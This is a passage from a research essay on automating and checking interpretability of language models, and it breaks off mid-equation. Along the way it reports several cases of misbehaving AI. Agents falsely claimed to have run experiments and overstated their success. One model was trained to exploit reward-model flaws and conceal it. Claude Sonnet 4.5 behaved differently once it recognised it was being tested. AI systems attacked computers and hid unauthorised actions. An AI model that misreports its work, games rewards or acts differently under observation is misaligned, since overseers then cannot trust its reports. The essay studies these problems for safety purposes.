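A newer method does without a feature dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations at one token and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to reproduce the original list. Training rewards the pair for making the following error small:

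‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

Here *h* is the original list, *V*(*h*) is the verbaliser's text and *R* is the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important about the activations, the reconstructor can't recover it, and the error grows.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable. Two copies of a language model could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. After training, the descriptions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

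Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began its answer, and often before the prompt contained any obvious clue. This led researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The tool could reveal the language problem in the activations without anyone first suspecting it, but people had to guess the cause and search the data.

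The researchers also tested whether the descriptions help an AI agent investigate another model without human guidance. The agent investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been taught about the flaws of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Its developers then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. An investigation succeeded if the agent discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited such flaws.

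According to the technology site Noqta, agents with the new tool succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with under 3 percent for agents without it. That is a real improvement, but most attempts still failed. These figures probably apply to agents that could not see the target's training data. Agents that could search only the earliest training data quickly found the documents about reward models, and the tool didn't help them any further. Feature dictionaries didn't reliably help agents in any version of the test. The new tool's success also depended on reading the right layer. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive behind them.

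The descriptions contain little about mechanism. In one example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance, but they couldn't show how that answer reached the output. The researchers needed a circuit graph to see that, and in the graph a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

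A description covers what the activations contain at one token in one layer. It doesn't show which earlier computation produced them, how layers combine their information, or what algorithm the model uses. The verbaliser is also an unexplained neural network, so nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given phrase. Its descriptions often contain made-up details, such as a historical source that a passage about Korean history never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at several tokens.

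Each description is about 500 tokens long, which takes a person perhaps a minute and a half to read. Describing every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and reading 10,000 descriptions would take around 250 hours. People therefore have to read a selection or rely on another model's summary.

### Explaining how parts interact

Khan and colleagues tested whether agents can explain a circuit that other software has already located. Their agent, HYVE, examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe when the component is active and what it attends to, then forms a hypothesis about the component's role. To test the hypothesis, it plans and runs an experiment, such as disabling the component or copying in its activity from another input. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to three in total. After examining every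 component, it writes an explanation of what the whole circuit does.

The researchers needed circuits with known answers that no model could have memorised from published papers. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained so that their weights looked more natural. The circuits have 163 components in all.

One of these networks reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each letter as x or not x, and an attention head then averages these marks. HYVE described the first component correctly. It also correctly said that the head computes a running fraction, but it said the head attends mainly to the x's, when it attends equally to every position so far. This earned half credit.

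The table shows the results, in percent, for the four language models that Khan and colleagues tried in HYVE.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for a component's role | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Quality of the written description | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Right account of the whole task | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

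The first row overstates the agents' ability. There were only five categories, and 72 of the 163 components were in one of them, so an agent that always chose that category would score 44 percent. The written descriptions are a better measure of understanding, and on those the best model scored only 59 percent of the available marks.

The three stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and most failures came in testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of basic programming errors. Claude's code almost always ran, but its experiments were more likely to be poor tests of the hypothesis. A typical weak experiment disabled a component and showed that the network then performed worse. This is evidence that the component matters, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations of what it does.

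Agents could also get the right answer without studying the mechanism. When the researchers removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It described the task correctly as often as HYVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the network.

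The circuits were also tiny, with an average of 1.94 components and never more than ten. Circuits that people have analysed in real language models are often several times larger, and Anthropic's graphs are larger still. A circuit of two components has only one possible link, so the benchmark barely tests whether agents can follow many interacting parts.

Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HYVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. They chose ten components, some of which only looked important, and worked out the reference answers with their own experiments. People then rated the agents' descriptions.

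| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude did its best work on an attention head that it first thought carried the third number to the end of the prompt. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude proposed that it was a backup for two others. Disabling all three reduced the model's accuracy considerably further, which supported the new hypothesis. Backup heads had also complicated the human analysis of name completion in GPT-2 small.

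Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark's small artificial circuits but the worst on real ones, where it often treated signals that merely correlated with the answer as causes. Ten components are too few to tell whether Claude or GPT-5.4 did better, but Gemini's results show that success on small artificial circuits doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

HYVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per benchmark circuit with the three commercial models, so even repeated attempts would be far cheaper than human analysis. Its published results only include models up to early 2026. Judging by GPT-6 Astra's results on binaries, newer models probably make far fewer coding errors, which should help. Whether they also design better experiments is uncertain.

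### Agents that run whole projects

Other agents begin without a circuit. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person states a topic and four agents do the rest in turn. The first proposes hypotheses, using a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. The second designs and runs experiments using a library of 32 standard methods. The third checks whether the results are sound and hold up with other data or models, and the fourth decides whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

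The researchers tested Mechanist on claims from 16 recent interpretability papers. The agents received each claim but not the paper or its code, and had to design their own experiments. Three human experts then graded the work. Mechanist scored between 83 and 92 percent for its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, about 9 to 13 percentage points higher than Claude Code. It did less well on safety topics, averaging 67 percent.

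These scores measure how well the agents carried out the research. They don't show whether the agents could have made the discoveries, because each project began with the finding it was meant to test.

Mechanist also ran projects on new questions, including how language models handle false beliefs. A model might be told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either where the final is or where James thinks it is. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, Mechanist found one attention head that mattered for reporting James's belief. Disabling this head cut accuracy on belief questions from 86 to 34 percent but had little effect on factual questions. Disabling a different group of heads cut accuracy on factual questions from 78 to 21 percent.

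The system then used this finding to correct the models' mistakes by amplifying the appropriate heads. This raised accuracy by 15.3 percentage points in a model with 410 million parameters, 8.8 points in one with 1 billion (Pythia-1B) and 3.5 points in one with 2.8 billion. The larger models may have had fewer errors to correct, or the heads may have mattered less in them. The study doesn't show that the approach works on a model a thousand times larger.

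The belief study is similar in kind to work that research teams did by hand on GPT-2 small. Wang, Fang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and criteria to safeguard reliability. One reason for caution is that agents' reports can be false. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have disabled components and measured the effect when their code showed they had not.

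### Choosing what to investigate

Agents can already produce many plausible research questions. Mechanist generated 140 hypotheses in each of four areas. But another language model, rather than human researchers, rated a sample for novelty and importance, and nobody has tested most of the hypotheses.

AI does best when people have already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and measured the results on public benchmarks. The best of the agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results.

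*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a less encouraging test by Epoch AI from October 2026. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their success. Newer models came closer to matching the human technique, but they already knew about it from their training.

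Both tests gave the agents a number to improve, so that doesn't explain why the results differed. Chen and colleagues compared agents with what a researcher could do in a day, while Epoch AI compared them with a successful published idea. Agents may be better than people at quickly trying many variations but worse at finding an unusual approach that matters. This reading is tentative because Epoch AI used only one technique.

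Interpretability research often has no metric to optimize. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post, argues that automated interpretability research is likely to make progress but may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Finding out whether a model has a hidden goal is not a well-specified objective, because an agent that finds nothing can't tell whether it has finished.

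AI companies give a more optimistic account of their own work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This figure covers incremental work between major shifts in approach, so it probably includes many small choices, such as which experiment to run next. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met an average of 65 percent of the requirements on a set of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects.

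### What share can machines explain?

The machines' share *a* in the labour equation should include only explanations that people would keep after checking, because people have to redo the rest by hand. The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence.

| Kind of work | Range for *a* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant parts | 0.95 to 1 | Software can score every connection once people choose a behaviour and prompts |
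| Labelling | 0.9 to 0.99 | Machines' labels resemble people's, though both can be wrong |
| Explaining interactions | 0.3 to 0.8 | The best agent explained 8 of 10 components in a real circuit, but frontier models' circuits are much larger |
| Choosing what to investigate | 0.1 to 0.5 | Agents handle many small decisions but matched little of a new human idea |

The range for labelling covers only descriptions of when a feature becomes active. If labels also had to describe how the feature affects the output, *a* would be lower, because that requires the kind of experiment HYVE often failed at. The range for interactions is wide because no one has measured agents' success on circuits with hundreds of components. The range for choosing what to investigate is a share of decisions rather than of parts, so it can't go directly into the equation.

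If a person needs ten minutes to label a feature and one minute to check a machine's label, labelling ten million features by hand (*a* = 0) takes 930 person-years. With *a* between 0.9 and 0.99, that falls to between 176 and 101 person-years. If a person needs 12 hours to explain a circuit and one hour to check a machine's explanation, explaining 100,000 circuits by hand takes 670 person-years. With *a* between 0.3 and 0.8, that falls to between 480 and 180. Under these assumptions, explaining circuits would take more human time than labelling features, even though there are a hundred times as many features.

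## Who checks the explanations that machines write?

Once machines explain nearly every part of a model, most of the work left for people is checking those explanations. Suppose again that a model has a million parts and that a person needs an hour to explain each one by hand, but that checking a machine's explanation takes one minute instead of three. If machines explain 99 percent of the parts, people need 10,000 hours to explain the rest and 16,500 hours to check the machines' work. The total is 26,500 hours, or about 15 person-years. If machines explain 99.9 percent, the total falls only to 17,650 hours, and 94 percent of that is checking.

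In one minute, a person can compare a label with a few passages of text but can't run an experiment. At ten minutes each, checking the 990,000 explanations in the first case would take 165,000 hours.

### What sampling saves and what it misses

Reading a random 5 percent of the 990,000 explanations takes 825 hours, compared with 16,500 hours for all of them, and gives the overall error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Reading only 1,000 explanations would take about 17 hours and give an error rate of 10 percent to within about two points.

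Sampling is much worse at finding rare errors. If 20 of the explanations wrongly describe a dangerous mechanism as harmless, a 5 percent sample has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. If auditors notice only half of the errors they see, the chance of catching at least one falls to 40 percent. If only one explanation is wrong, the sample will probably miss it. Even if auditors find no errors in the sample, the collection could still contain up to 58 wrong explanations, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

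Auditors can improve their chances of finding important errors by focusing on explanations that others depend on, since errors in these can spread through copying, as they did in gene databases. But auditors may skip a dangerous mechanism if its label makes it seem harmless. Automatic tests can cover every explanation, including those nobody reads, so the value of auditing a sample depends partly on how much the tests can establish.

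### Predicting activations

A label that passes the usual prediction test should describe what activates the feature in passages like those tested, but a wrong label can still pass if it describes something that tends to occur alongside the real trigger.

A flawed test can also reveal the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a test whose results Neuronpedia stores for many GPT-2 features. A language model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in passages that didn't. A simple rule that counted marks, and was given the number the software used in inactive passages, could tell the two kinds apart 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models that read the labels.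 A rule without that information still scored 90.2 percent on a new set of 500 features, while the language models scored 84.4 percent.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and the labels contained information. In a fairer version of a related test, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it read the right label, and 0.01 when it read another feature's label. But a high score alone doesn't show that a label is good, so Chen recommends publishing each score beside the best score a rule can achieve without reading the label.

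*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. Chen cites studies in which dictionaries for networks with random weights scored nearly as well as dictionaries for trained ones. A label can therefore pass even if its feature reflects nothing the model has learned.

### Disabling parts or swapping their values

A feature might predict that a review is positive, make the model write more positively when researchers amplify it, or represent the model's judgement of the review. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that these are different claims and need different tests. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature and see how the model's output responds.

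Disabling part of a network shows at most that the part matters on the inputs tested, which is why HYVE's experiments often settled little. Swapping values is a stronger test when the explanation predicts a particular new answer. For example, replacing the values for Texas with those for California changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

Wrong explanations can pass these tests too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a small logic circuit in which one part supplies the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Disabling only one of those two makes the output wrong, but disabling both leaves it unchanged. A researcher who tests parts one at a time will therefore wrongly conclude that all three are necessary.

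The result also depends on what replaces the disabled part. Setting its output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurred during training, so the damage may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. Hadad and colleagues also found that circuits matching small image-recognition networks on sampled inputs stopped matching them after tiny changes to those inputs.

### Reconstructing activity

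A natural language autoencoder describes a list of activations in words, and it passes its test if a second model can reconstruct the activations from that description. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this shows only that the description identifies the activations, which a false description can also do. For example, someone can pick out a guest at a party as "the woman drinking champagne" even if her glass contains sparkling water.

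Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this objection. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, so the test does favour true claims. But false claims on the right topic helped more than unrelated false claims. A claim that names the wrong historical document, for example, still gives the second model the right topic. The differences were also too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

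A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in models' responses and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

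Another AI then read the original transcripts and predicted which edits would change the behaviour. Its predictions didn't improve when it had access to a natural language autoencoder, a feature dictionary, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

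Each investigation cost one or two dollars, and the results came from measurements rather than from an AI's opinion. This makes the method a promising automatic check for claims about what in a prompt causes a behaviour. It can't check claims about the mechanism inside the model, because different mechanisms can produce the same response to the same edits.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can also test an explainer on networks whose circuits they already know, such as the 84 that Khan and colleagues used for HYVE. Training penalised any contribution from outside the intended circuit, so the short program behind each network serves as an answer key. Khan and colleagues left out two networks based on the well-known name-completion task because an agent might have memorised the published answer.

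An explainer that passes the test can recover the right answer in small networks of this kind, but Gemini's failures on Llama-3-8B show that it may not be able to do so in real models.

A wrong description can pass if the grader is lenient. Khan and colleagues had two AI models grade each answer and kept the lower score. These scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of ten tasks.

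### Comparing agents with human experts

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested another option by comparing an agent's explanations with experts' published ones. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to study one component of a circuit at a time. In each round, it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It could see which tokens an attention head attends to, copy in activity from another prompt, and identify the words that intermediate activity most promotes. After an average of 14 tool calls per component, it wrote a description. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched.

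Across six tasks, the agent agreed with the experts often but not consistently. A simpler system, in which Claude wrote an explanation in one step from a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well. Letting the agent choose experiments may add little, but the comparison considered only final answers, so an agent that tested its explanation on new kinds of prompts received no more credit than one that guessed correctly.

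The published explanations were not always reliable either. For example, the head labeled "previous token" usually attended elsewhere. When a published explanation was wrong, an agent could lose marks for giving the correct one.

Memorisation was harder to detect. When asked about the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, Claude listed the components' exact positions and roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the answer. Yet during its analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes. On another task, it produced an explanation close to the published one from the prompts alone.

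To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 percent of each result was noise, so it was not simply reciting the answer from memory. Smaller amounts of noise made little difference, either because memory filled the gaps or because Claude could still detect the pattern.

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no human answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Experts' groups of heads scored much better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The check can show that heads belong together, but not that the description of their shared job is correct.

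### What could replace byte matching?

Byte matching worked for Heumann's agents because a persuasive comment could not make the wrong code match. A similar check for networks might require an explanation to reproduce the model's output on every input. But an exact copy of the network would pass without helping anyone understand it. A useful check therefore has to reward simplicity as well as accuracy.

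The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known as ARC, has proposed measuring both in bits, the unit of information. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* adds two quantities together:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A complicated explanation increases the first quantity, and an inaccurate one increases the second. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". The inputs have 256 possible combinations, each of which could have produced either output, so without an explanation the total is 256 bits. The last gate outputs "true" if either of its inputs is true, which happens three quarters of the time for random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. The best explanation is that the two halves of the circuit always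 give opposite answers, so one of them must be true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

Under this scheme, copying a network gains little because the copy takes so many bits to describe. A long list of memorised facts can still count as a good explanation if nothing shorter exists. But people can't necessarily understand a description just because it is short. ARC's example has only 15 gates, not counting negations, and when ARC described the method in 2024, it was still designing algorithms to apply it to neural networks.

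### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof is the strictest candidate for checking an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can turn an explanation into a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A more accurate explanation allows a stronger guarantee, and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small networks to prove minimum levels of accuracy. Each network has one layer and one attention head, and picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its average accuracy of 99.9 percent but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A proof that uses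 the explanation takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95 percent accuracy. A shorter proof takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70 percent.

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small effects that look like noise. A proof must assume these effects combine in the worst possible way, even if they usually cancel out. The problem grows with every additional component, so having more people or machines write proofs would not solve it.

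| Work | Network | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | One layer, one attention head | Minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Somani, small model | About 8,000 parameters | Two circuits, on 128 inputs each |
| Somani, larger model | A modified network of GPT-2's size | One circuit with three connections, on 1,280 prompts |
| Ladner and Althoff | GPT-2, one layer at a time | How far a dictionary can differ from the model near a given sentence |
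| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | 33 million parameters | Informative guarantees for single layers, but none for the whole model |

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) proves that the largest circuit in the table chooses the correct closing quotation mark. The proof applies to an altered model, in which short programs replace some attention heads and a standard type of calculation has been removed. In a similar task with brackets, the circuit was exact only if it included all 144 attention heads, so it simplified very little.

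*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes deriving proofs automatically from a feature dictionary, so people don't have to write one for each model. The errors are still too large for the proofs to guarantee anything useful about a whole network.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the dictionaries themselves in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* and found that replacing one word with a synonym could change roughly half of the 20 most active features in a GPT-2 dictionary. In one example, features about growing a pathogen culture were replaced by features about workplace culture, which could lead an auditor to approve a dangerous request. Some of these changes may reflect real changes in the model, since such edits also changed its next-word prediction 21 percent of the time. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on the mismatch between dictionary and model in each layer,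 and retraining one dictionary reduced the proven limit by about 90 percent. Their method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole of GPT-2, and Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

ARC considers proofs about large networks unrealistic and instead assumes that unexplained parts don't combine in any special way unless someone finds evidence that they do. For the network that picks the largest number, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a related method can outperform random testing, but only on untrained networks. The assumption is a serious weakness for safety because it ignores unexplained structure, such as a hidden mechanism.

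### Can an AI be trusted to explain itself?

Natural language autoencoders use a copy of a model to describe that model. If the original has a hidden goal, the copy might share it and leave it out of the description. Even if the copy doesn't deliberately omit anything, it could have the same blind spots as the original. Training for accurate reconstruction discourages omissions but doesn't eliminate them.

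One reply is to confirm important findings with an independent method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could tell it was being tested, even when its answers didn't mention being tested. The descriptions suggested this more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld respond that the same pattern would appear if the activations merely recorded that a prompt looked artificial. The experiments confirm that the descriptions reflect something real, but not that the interpretation is correct. Independent checks can also take hours of human work, so they are practical only for the most important findings.

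Developers could instead use a weaker model they trust not to deceive them. Even if it misses some of the stronger model's concepts, it can propose experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper model could carry out successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus. The measured effect of an edit is valid whichever model suggests it, so people don't have to trust the investigator's judgement. They still have to trust the software that records the results, and an investigator can mislead them by leaving out a revealing experiment.

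Planted test cases show whether an AI interpreter finds problems that people already know about. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. Tools that worked well alone often failed to help an AI investigator. The investigator did best with tools that examine only a model's responses. Models that learned the hidden behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations.

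Success on planted cases may not carry over to problems that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of tool, all of which had helped investigators find planted behaviours, but none helped predict natural ones. A capable interpreter might also recognise planted cases and report honestly only when it expects people to know the answer. To prevent this, auditors would have to make planted cases indistinguishable from real work, which is difficult if models can tell tests from ordinary use.

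## Do researchers still aim at complete understanding?

Two leading interpretability teams used to aim to explain every mechanism in a neural network. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned to practical safety problems instead, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Between those dates, one of the researchers who first studied InceptionV1 neuron by neuron argued that networks are far easier to interpret than the field had come to believe. Researchers disagree about how much labour a complete explanation would take, what it would look like, and whether anyone needs one.

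### Amodei's target for 2027

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years, people would be able to scan an advanced model much as doctors scan a patient, with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power.

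A scan like this doesn't require a complete explanation, but Amodei expected it to involve very large inventories of concepts and circuits. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei wrote that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts and millions of circuits. Labelling a billion concepts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take 93,000 person-years. Amodei was counting on AI to write the labels and hoped to automate the search for circuits too.

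Amodei also wanted more time. Limits on exports of advanced chips to China might give the United States a lead of one or two years, and it could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Extra time reduces the number of people needed to label features by hand. Labelling ten million features takes about 3,700 people over three months, but only 465 over two years. Labelling a billion concepts would take 46,000 people even over two years.

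The deadline is now at most 13 months away, and the goal still looks distant. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), Anthropic considers its methods for monitoring a model's internal activity too unreliable to be the main defence, although they can help find problems that people would miss by reading the model's output. In tests of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, AI agents discovered a planted motive in only 12 to 15 percent of attempts.

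Human investigators have done better. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a flaw, while developers checking a new model don't know whether there is one to find.

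### Is there an explanation short enough to grasp?

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that a full explanation people can use may not exist. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model. They reason that if such a short description captured what the model does, developers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same things. The need for such large models is thus evidence against a short explanation.

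This argument is convincing for the facts that a model has memorised. Li found that each fact seems to take up a fixed amount of space, so nobody can summarise a million unrelated dates in a paragraph. The argument is less convincing for procedures. Few interpretability researchers hope to describe a whole model in one paragraph. Nobody can remember all the source code of a large game either, but a programmer can look up any function and understand it.

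The argument does show that no single person could know a complete account. At 20 words each, the labels for ten million features would total 200 million words, which would take one person more than seven years of full-time work to read. An organisation could divide the reading, but its members would then depend on summaries and on one another.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to other complex systems. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and a driver often can't say why they chose a particular parking space. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find a pattern that represents a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as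 a sign that single components reveal little. The result could also mean that models contain many backups, like the spare name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to promising interpretability methods that later disappointed. For example, saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision, but a 2020 study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. They conclude that the field should receive fewer resources, though they don't want all such research to stop.

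### Why two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's team reached part of the same conclusion from its own experience. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, including their own. Feature dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly use tools to work through long tasks, and most existing methods work poorly on such behaviour.

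The team spent much of 2024 on feature dictionaries and judged its progress mainly by how accurately a dictionary could reconstruct a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from a few dictionary features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Dictionaries did help researchers find things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person or thing.

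The team now tests its methods on what it calls proxy tasks, problems in current models that resemble those it expects in future models. A typical task is to predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes. The team aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks, after which researchers look for a task that can test what they think they have learned.

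Nanda and colleagues argue that an additional researcher will probably do more good by working on a practical problem than by pursuing a complete account of a neural network. They accept that more time and investment might make a complete account possible, but they don't estimate how many hours it would take. They want results within about ten years, and especially value work that produces them in two to five.

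Nanda, who leads the team, has been blunter in interviews. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees about it. Wiblin also says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that means from 5 to 300, the workforce doubled about six times, which is at least as fast as frontier models seem to have grown, so a shortage of people is unlikely to be the only reason for Nanda's pessimism.

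The change drew some criticism in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third, apparently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

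Anthropic's reasons are mostly about urgency. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One concern is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing so than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who only read what a model writes may therefore miss more of its planning.

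The team also has new work because Claude and other AI systems have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its instructions and surroundings led it to act. The team continues to do basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

These reasons would apply even if a complete account were easy to produce. But the new time horizon rules out producing one by hand. Anthropic had an estimated 40 people working on interpretability in September 2025, and labelling ten million features would take them 23 years.

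### What one audit needed

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much people can learn about a model without understanding it completely. Nanda and colleagues report that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognising when researchers were testing it, and it then chose the most ethical action. The tests were therefore measuring whether the model noticed them rather than how it would behave in ordinary use.

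Lindsey's team changed the model's activations during the tests. The best method needed only two contrasting prompts. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gives a direction *v* that roughly represents awareness of being tested. The researchers then replaced the model's activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

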